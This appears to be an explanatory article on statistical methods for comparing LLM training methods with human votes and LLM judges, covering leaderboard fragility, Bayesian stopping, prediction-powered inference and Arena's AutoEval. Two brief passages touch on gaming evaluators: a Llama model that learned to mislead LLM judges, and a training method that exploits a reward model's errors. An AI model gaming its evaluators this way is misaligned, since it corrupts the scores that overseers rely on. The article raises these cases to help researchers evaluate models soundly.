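A large number of votes doesn't guarantee a settled ranking either. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes with the most influence on leaderboards. Removing 0.003% of the votes in Arena data changed the top model. This was a worst case because they chose which votes to remove, and random losses would matter much less, but it shows that the leading models were nearly tied. Rankings from LLM judges were not consistently more or less fragile than human ones.

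Testing repeatedly while votes come in causes a similar problem. Suppose a researcher tests after every 50 votes, up to 500, and stops as soon as the result is significant. If people have no preference, the chance of declaring a winner is then about 19% instead of 5%.

People can keep checking public leaderboards indefinitely, and each new model may need to be tested against every existing one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses stricter thresholds that remain valid under continuous checking. Under those thresholds, the order of the two models was not established in five of nine neighbouring pairs on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. One of the five would have counted as settled under an ordinary test.

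### Starting from the judge's track record

The calculations so far leave out the judge's verdict, which is also evidence. A Bayesian calculation starts with the odds that the judge picked the right method and updates them with each human vote. The researcher can also stop collecting votes as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the judge prefers A, and judges like it pick the right winner 80% of the time, the average for the three cheap judges that Han and Kim tested. The odds then start at 4 to 1 in favour of A. Assume that people prefer the better method at a known rate $p$, so B gets a share $p$ of the votes if it is better and $1-p$ if A is. Each vote for B multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote for A divides them by the same amount. When B is ahead by $L$ votes, the odds that B is better are

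$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^L.$$

For the odds that the judge was wrong to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, the votes must multiply them by $4 \times 19 = 76$. If $p$ is 0.6, each vote for B multiplies the odds by 1.5, and since $1.5^{11}$ is about 86, a lead of 11 is enough. B's lead grows by an average of $2p - 1$ per vote, or 0.2 here, so reaching 11 takes about 55 votes.

| Better method's human win rate | Lead needed | Expected votes if B is better | Votes in the fixed-size test |
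|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 15 | 47 |
| 60% | 11 | 55 | 194 |
| 55% | 22 | 220 | 783 |
| 52% | 55 | 1,375 | about 4,900 |

The expected numbers are averages, and individual studies vary a lot. At 60%, the standard deviation is 36 votes, so a study that needs 90 votes is not unusual.

The judge's track record makes surprisingly little difference. At 60%, the required lead is 8 votes if the judge is no better than a coin toss, and 15 if it is right in 22 cases out of 23, like Han and Kim's best judges. The size of the human preference matters much more. (Even 80% is probably generous for two similar training methods, since it comes from pairs of models with a clear human winner.)

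These savings depend on the assumption that one method really is better by the stated amount. Suppose B has 33 votes and A has 22. This result is 86 times as likely if people prefer B by 60 to 40 as if they prefer A by 60 to 40, but only three times as likely as if they have no preference.

If people are evenly split and the researcher keeps counting, B will eventually get 11 votes ahead by luck. This is less likely if the researcher also stops when the odds in A's favour reach 19 to 1, which takes a 4-vote lead for A. With that rule, an even split would still lead the researcher to overturn the judge 27% of the time. An 11-vote lead for B is therefore good evidence that A isn't clearly better, but it doesn't establish that B is. A researcher who considers an even split likely should give it its own prior probability, and will then need more votes.

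In the DPO study, 58% of about 220 effective votes is a lead of 35. With $p = 0.55$, the odds that people prefer DPO to PPO come to about 280 to 1, even starting from 4 to 1 in favour of PPO. The result is also about 11 times as likely under a 55% preference for DPO as under a draw. (GPT-4's verdict with the simple prompt was close to a draw itself, so starting at 4 to 1 gives it too much credit. Strong correlation within the volunteers' votes would lower both figures.)

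Stopping early doesn't bias the Bayesian odds, which are the same whether the researcher planned 55 votes or stopped because the lead reached 11. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a related tool from the UK AI Security Institute, which stops an automatically scored test once the Bayesian interval for the score is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trial evaluations, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned runs without materially changing the results. The tool requires the test questions to be in random order. Prompts for human votes need random ordering too, because if all the maths prompts came first, an alignment method that was good only at maths could win before the other prompts appeared.

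### Spot checks

An expert who reads a few outputs can't measure a close preference, but can find a serious defect. If a defect appears in a share $d$ of a method's outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ random outputs is $1 - (1-d)^k$. For 30 outputs and a defect in 10% of them, the chance is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96%. It drops to 79% for a defect in 5% of outputs and 26% for one in 1%.

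These figures assume that the reader recognises the defect on sight. A reader who notices it only half the time has a 79% chance of finding a defect that appears in 10% of outputs. Finding nothing in 30 outputs is only weak reassurance, since the defect could still appear in nearly 10% of the model's outputs.

When a reader compares two methods on 30 pairs of outputs, the measured preference has a margin of error of 18 percentage points. If people prefer B by 60 to 40, the reader has only about an 18% chance of getting a significant result. If they prefer it by 52 to 48, a typical reader will choose A more often than B about a third of the time. Even for a known defect, distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5% requires about 430 outputs from each method.

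A spot check can still overturn a judge's conclusion if it finds a defect bad enough to disqualify the method, as with the Llama model that had learned to mislead LLM judges. Without such a defect, preferring B after reading 30 answers is weak evidence against a judge that chose A after comparing 805.

### Contests that human panels can't settle

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) found that the choice of loss function, the formula a method minimises during training, matters very little. Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters using DPO and 19 variants of it, with five random seeds each. None significantly outperformed DPO after correction for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li puts the typical effect of the loss function at about one point, compared with about 50 points for model size.

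These are points of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems with known answers. No one asked people which answers they preferred, so the results don't show that human win rates would also differ by only one point. A method could change the tone and length of a model's answers without affecting its accuracy in maths.

The one-point figure is also less certain than it seems. The variants' average scores ranged from 4.1 points above DPO to 11.5 below it, with standard deviations of around 2 points across seeds. With five runs per method and such a strict significance threshold, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Li's paper gives 1 point as the detectable difference, but this can't be right, because ORPO's 4.1-point lead wasn't significant. Rankings also changed with model size. At seven billion parameters, SimPO was the most accurate of the five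 methods tested (85.8%), followed by DPO (83.9%).

If people preferred one loss function to another only 51% of the time, detecting the difference would take about 19,600 votes, according to the table. At the AlpacaFarm study's rates, these would cost about $5,900, which many laboratories can afford. Experts who spent four minutes on each comparison would need about 1,300 hours. But more votes can't solve two other problems.

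The choice of raters can shift a result in a way that more votes don't correct. In Jha's study, replacing experts with crowd workers changed win rates with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If direct comparisons vary as much, a 51% result from one kind of rater is almost no evidence of which method the other kind would prefer, however many votes were collected. Even a weak influence shared by all the votes limits how much extra votes help. Lee calculates that if all the votes in a study have a correlation of just 0.001 with one another, the effective sample size can never exceed 1,000. A 55% preference needs slightly more than that for 90% power.

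The other problem is that people vote on trained models, not on methods. A study with 19,600 votes can establish that one DPO model is slightly better than one SimPO model, but the result might change if the researchers retrained both with different seeds. Suppose the human win rate varied by 2 points from one pair of training runs to the next, similar to the variation in Li's accuracy scores. Detecting a one-point advantage for one method would then take about 30 pairs of training runs, even with unlimited votes on each pair.

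Before measuring a difference this small, the researcher should ask whether it would affect anyone's choice of method. If a 52–48 preference wouldn't outweigh a difference in training cost, there is no need to collect 4,900 votes to find out which method people prefer. A study planned around a 60–40 preference needs far fewer votes. Even if it finds no winner, it can show whether a large lead reported by the judge was wrong.

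## Combining a small human sample with judge scores

Two hundred human votes are usually too few to confirm that people prefer one method by 55 to 45. But if an LLM judge has already compared the two methods on thousands of prompts, a researcher can use the same votes to estimate the judge's errors and correct its win rate. The gain in precision depends on how well the judge predicts individual votes, and it is usually modest when the methods are close.

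### Inverting the judge's errors

The earlier formula gave the judge's win rate $j$ from the human win rate $h$ and the judge's accuracies $s$ and $t$, on comparisons where people prefer A and where they prefer B. Solving it for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{j - (1-t)}{s+t-1}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges. In the earlier example, the judge gave A a win rate of 52.5%, with $s = 0.80$ and $t = 0.70$. The corrected win rate is $(0.525 - 0.30)/0.50$, or 45%, so A's narrow win becomes a loss.

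The corrected figure is much less precise than the original. Its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+t-1)^2}\left[\frac{j(1-j)}{N} + \frac{h^2 s(1-s)}{m_A} + \frac{(1-h)^2\, t(1-t)}{m_B}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons the judge made, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of human-labelled comparisons in which people preferred A and B. Suppose the judge compared the methods on 805 prompts, and 200 human votes split 90 to 110. If $s$ and $t$ were known exactly, dividing by 0.5 would double the judge's margin of error to 6.9 points. Because they come from only 200 votes, the margin is 13.8 points, and the interval runs from 31% to 59%.

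The 200 votes alone have a margin of error of 6.9 points. The correction has a larger one because it uses the votes only to estimate $s$ and $t$, and ignores that people chose A in 90 of the 200 comparisons. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the correction would have a smaller margin than a plain count of the same votes only if the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's were above one half, and here it is about one quarter.

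The correction does let researchers reuse old votes. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the labelled comparisons contain a different mix of wins and losses from the new ones, provided $s$ and $t$ are the same in both. Researchers could therefore measure the two rates once and apply them to every new pair of methods, as long as the rates don't change from pair to pair.

In the study of Reddit summaries, rates from one match-up gave badly wrong corrections for another, even though the judge, the prompt, the opponent and the volunteers' instructions were the same in both. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 chose DPO over PPO in 54% of pairs, and the volunteers chose it in 58%. The rates from that match-up necessarily correct GPT-4's figure to 58%, but the rates from the match-up between the SFT model and PPO (about 0.63 and 0.91) would change it to 84%. Applying the DPO rates to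 the SFT match-up would give the SFT model a win rate of −9%.

Fiedler found a similar failure on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates widened this gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

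So $s$ and $t$ have to come from the methods in the comparison. A direct contest between two methods requires human votes on answers from both, and a benchmark with a fixed opponent requires a separate set of votes for each method. Once researchers have these votes, they can use them in a better way.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's average over all comparisons and adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

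$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if the judge chose A in comparison $i$ and 0 if it chose B, and $y_i$ codes the human vote the same way. The first sum covers all $N$ comparisons, and the second covers a random sample of $n$ comparisons that people also judged.

Suppose the judge chooses A in 52.5% of 10,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 200, people choose A 94 times (47%) and the judge chooses A 109 times (54.5%). The estimate of how often people would choose A across all 10,000 is 52.5 + (47 − 54.5), or 45%. This is 2 points below the people's 47% because the judge chose A 2 points more often in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain prompts that suited A.

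With a judge this inaccurate, an adjustment of 2 points is too large because it adds about as much noise as it removes. The usual refinement, PPI++, multiplies every judge score by a weight $\lambda$, chosen to minimize the variance. The best weight here is about 0.5, which gives 46%. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, leaving only the human votes, so with enough labels the method should do no worse than ignoring the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a 2026 comparison of the two corrections, found this correction more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts.

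With the best weight and plentiful judge scores, the effective sample size is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. The judge can remove only the part of the variation in votes that it predicts, and that part is $r^2$. With $r = 0.5$, the 200 votes are worth about 267, and the margin of error falls from 6.9 to 6.0 points.

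| Correlation $r$ | Agreement with people in an even contest | Human votes saved | Votes needed to detect a 55% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none | 783 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 9% | 713 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 587 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 49% | 399 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% | 149 |

(The agreement column assumes that the judge errs equally often in both directions.)

When judges and people choose between two answers, $r$ is close to Cohen's kappa if their win rates are similar. Han and Kim's median judge, with a kappa of 0.22, would save about 5% of the human votes, and their best, with 0.30, about 9%. Their treatment of ties lowered those kappas, but even a kappa of 0.4 would save only 16%.

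A better judge can't fully solve this, because much of the variation in votes comes from the voters. In the study of Reddit summaries, the votes of two volunteers on the same pair had a correlation of about 0.28. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each summary couldn't predict which volunteers would disagree with the majority. Its $r^2$ with single votes could be at most about 0.28, so it would reduce the number of human votes needed by at most about 28%.

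On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. Even the better correction should be interpreted cautiously when the judge can barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### A false finding that disappeared

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that applies prediction-powered inference to standard statistical tests. One demonstration uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six LLMs from different providers scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. Trained human raters had also scored all the essays, and their scores, which serve as the correct answer, did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47).

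A test on the raw judge scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs differed significantly. The LLMs had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. The usual check would not have caught these errors, because the judges and human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.66 on 30 random essays per topic, which is conventionally called substantial agreement.

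When evalstats used 30 human ratings per topic to correct the judge scores, the p-value rose to 0.31, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. The squared correlation between judge and human scores was 0.42. With about 215 essays per topic, combining the 30 human ratings with the judge scores therefore gave about the same precision as 47 human ratings alone.

Arawjo then repeated the correction with 300 different random sets of 30 essays per topic. Only 3.7% of the sets produced a false finding in both the overall test and a comparison of two topics. The human ratings alone did exactly as well. The protection against false findings therefore came from the human ratings, and what the judges added was precision. (The study compares essay topics, but the statistics would be the same if the four groups were answers from four training methods.)

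High agreement can make a false finding more likely. In simulations with five-point scores, the uncorrected tests produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with high agreement has little random error, so even a small bias towards one group is statistically significant.

The correction can also reveal a real difference that the judge's scores hide. In a simulated example, a new prompt made a model's answers better and shorter, but the judge favoured longer answers and scored the new ones 0.08 points lower (out of 25). With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points in favour of the new prompt, close to the true gain of 1.5. That draw was fairly typical, but the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of repeated draws, so 15 labels were barely enough.

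Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and an $r^2$ of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with an $r^2$ below 0.2 not worth using. By that rule, few LLM judges would be worth using to compare training methods that perform similarly. The labels must also be separate from any data used to choose the judge or its prompt, or the correction would understate the judge's errors.

### Planning how many people to ask

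Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a two-stage study design. An LLM first rates all $N$ items, and people then rate a random subset. Because the researcher sets each item's chance of selection, the estimate is valid even if the LLM predicts human ratings badly.

If a study would need $n^*$ ratings with people alone, the share $\pi$ that people have to rate follows from

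$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} = \frac{N/n^* - 1}{1 - r^2}.$$

In Kim's main example, the target is equivalent to 200 human ratings, $r^2$ is 0.70, and the LLM rates 2,000 items. People need to rate only 65 to reach that target. However many items the LLM rates, people must rate at least $200 \times 0.30 = 60$.

An $r^2$ of 0.70 is optimistic for preference votes. With an $r^2$ of 0.25, the same study needs 154 human ratings. The 55–45 contest takes 783 votes with people alone. Kim's formula reduces this to 602 if the judge compares the methods on 8,000 prompts, but only to 776 if it compares them on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The judge helps only when it covers many more prompts than people do, so the researcher also has to generate new answers.

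At AlpacaFarm's rates, using the judge on 8,000 prompts would cost $96 and save 181 human votes, which would have cost $54. Collecting all 783 votes from crowd workers would therefore have been cheaper. With experts who take four minutes per comparison, the judge would save about 12 hours of work, which could make it worthwhile.

Each additional item the judge rates also helps less. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) measured how many of the top four results of a product search were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments to 30 human-labelled searches cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would have given without the judge. Sonnet judged 60,000 searches at a cost of $946, but 3,000 would have been nearly as good.

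The same method worked on a real ranking of three versions of a search system. Uncorrected LLM scores couldn't separate the versions. Correcting the scores with 100 human labels, which experts produced in two hours, identified the best version, and a live test on customers confirmed the ranking.

Kim also considers giving people more of the items on which the LLM predicts badly. In one example, $r^2$ is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The best split needs 94 human ratings, compared with about 101 if every item is equally likely to be chosen. The gain is small unless the LLM's reliability varies a lot, and Kim's largest saving was 12.9%. The design needs an estimate of $r^2$ in advance, and an overestimate leaves the study too small.

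#### Choosing the judge

A judge that ranks methods well doesn't necessarily save many human ratings. When people score each answer separately, the saving depends on how well the judge predicts the difference between two methods' scores on the same prompt. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) therefore rates automatic metrics by the squared correlation between human and automatic score differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A value of 0.4 means a comparison needs about 40% fewer human-rated items.

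The correction was tested on six translation datasets from WMT, with 11 to 17 systems each. Ordering the metrics by how much they narrowed the confidence intervals gave quite a different result from ordering them by how well they rank the systems. MetricX, a model trained to predict human ratings, narrowed the intervals much more than BLEU, an older measure of word overlap with a reference translation, though both helped somewhat. In principle, even a metric that tends to disagree with people can help, because the correction can give it a negative weight.

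The 95% intervals computed from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM judge of translations, alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

They also found that people should rate both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average with human ratings alone, and by 11% to 167% with the correction. For small samples, they suggest a permutation test, because the standard test can give too many false positives.

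### Why the saving is often less than half

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the evaluated model's own success rate $b$, then $r^2$ is at most one half. In that case, no unbiased correction that treats the judge as a black box can save more than half the human labels, however many verdicts the judge provides.

A judge that makes as many mistakes as the model it grades can't detect the model's mistakes precisely. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge marks 10 of the answers incorrectly. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and its ten mistakes are all false alarms. Even then, only half of the 20 answers it marks as wrong are actually wrong. The squared correlation between its marks and the true ones is 0.44, so adding the judge's marks makes 100 human labels worth at most 180.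 If the judge misses some of the wrong answers instead, the correlation is lower.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the judges' verdicts stayed below the limit, less than doubling the value of the human labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could in theory make each human label as useful as four.

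For preference votes, $b$ is a method's human win rate, so the theorem applies mainly when one method wins most of the votes. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview in 76% of 5,360 comparisons with other models. An LLM judge agreed with people 68% of the time. If that rate holds for these comparisons, using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about a quarter.

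The table above shows that in an even contest, a judge needs about 85% agreement with people to save more than half the votes. GPT-4's agreement on closely matched models was nearer 70%, which is too low to save that many. The theorem doesn't rule out a larger saving in a close contest, because a judge's 75% agreement is well above a method's 55% win rate.

### Checking only the disputed items

Researchers with a small budget can pick the wrong winner if they ask people only about the comparisons on which two LLM judges disagree, because judges often make the same mistakes.

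Suppose two judges agree on 800 of 1,000 comparisons and choose A in 440 of those, while people would choose A in 352. On the 200 disputed comparisons, people would choose A in 110. People would then choose A in 462 of the 1,000 comparisons, so they prefer B overall. A researcher who accepts the agreed verdicts and collects human votes only on the disputed comparisons will count 440 + 110 = 550 wins for A.

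A better plan is to collect 100 votes on each group and weight each vote by the number of comparisons it represents. A vote on an agreed comparison counts eight times because one in eight of those comparisons is sampled, and a vote on a disputed comparison counts twice because one in two is sampled. On average, A gets 44 votes in the agreed group and 55 in the disputed group, so its weighted total is $44 \times 8 + 55 \times 2 = 462$, which is correct. Without the weights, A would get 49.5% of the votes and the contest would look like a draw.

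Weighting can't correct for a group that has no chance of selection, and the estimate becomes very noisy if the chance is tiny. If each of the 800 agreed comparisons had a one in 400 chance of selection, about two human votes would represent all of them.

The same problem affects platforms that use earlier votes to decide which models to show. Extra votes on close pairs are useful. In October 2026, for example, the first-placed model on Arena's maths leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. But as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, an unweighted analysis gives more influence to the pairs that the platform showed most often. If preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking can then be wrong however many votes the platform collects.

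PP-Rank combines selection weights with a correction for judge bias. By favouring cheaper comparisons, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations without losing precision. A better judge reduces how much random selection the platform needs, but an imperfect judge provably can't reduce it to zero.

### Arena's AutoEval

Arena now publishes a provisional score for some models before people have voted on them. Its AutoEval uses a reward model, trained on millions of past votes, to compare the new model's answers with other models' answers to real users' prompts. The resulting votes go into the usual ranking formula along with human votes on the other models. Producing a score takes less than an hour, and Arena updates it once enough people have voted.

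To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored the models released after that. The resulting ranking correlated with the one from human votes at more than 0.98. Easy pairs could explain much of that figure, as with AlpacaFarm's 0.98, but the accuracy on close pairs is more impressive. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. On Arena's scale, a 15-point lead means a win rate of only about 52%.

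This is much better than the general-purpose LLM judges' results on close pairs, and it suggests that a judge trained on the relevant voters can have very little bias between ordinary new models. A researcher could reasonably use such a judge to choose which of ten trained versions to show to people. Arena suggests using AutoEval to make a shortlist.

AutoEval is riskier as the final judge of a training method. Its first score for a new model includes no human votes on that model, so nothing corrects the reward model if it misjudges the new model's answers. Researchers sometimes train their own reward models on Arena votes too. If such a reward model shares errors with Arena's, a method that exploits those errors would score high on AutoEval and then fall when people voted. Arena's test covered released models in general and didn't separate out those trained this way.

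AutoEval also inherits the tastes of Arena's voters, so it can't replace experts for a method that aims at accuracy.

Scores from Arena's text reward model could still serve as the judge scores in prediction-powered inference, with a few hundred human votes on the new method to correct them. Arena reports that the model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges. Even if that raised agreement with human votes from 65% to 75%, using the model would reduce the number of votes needed by only a quarter when two methods are closely matched.
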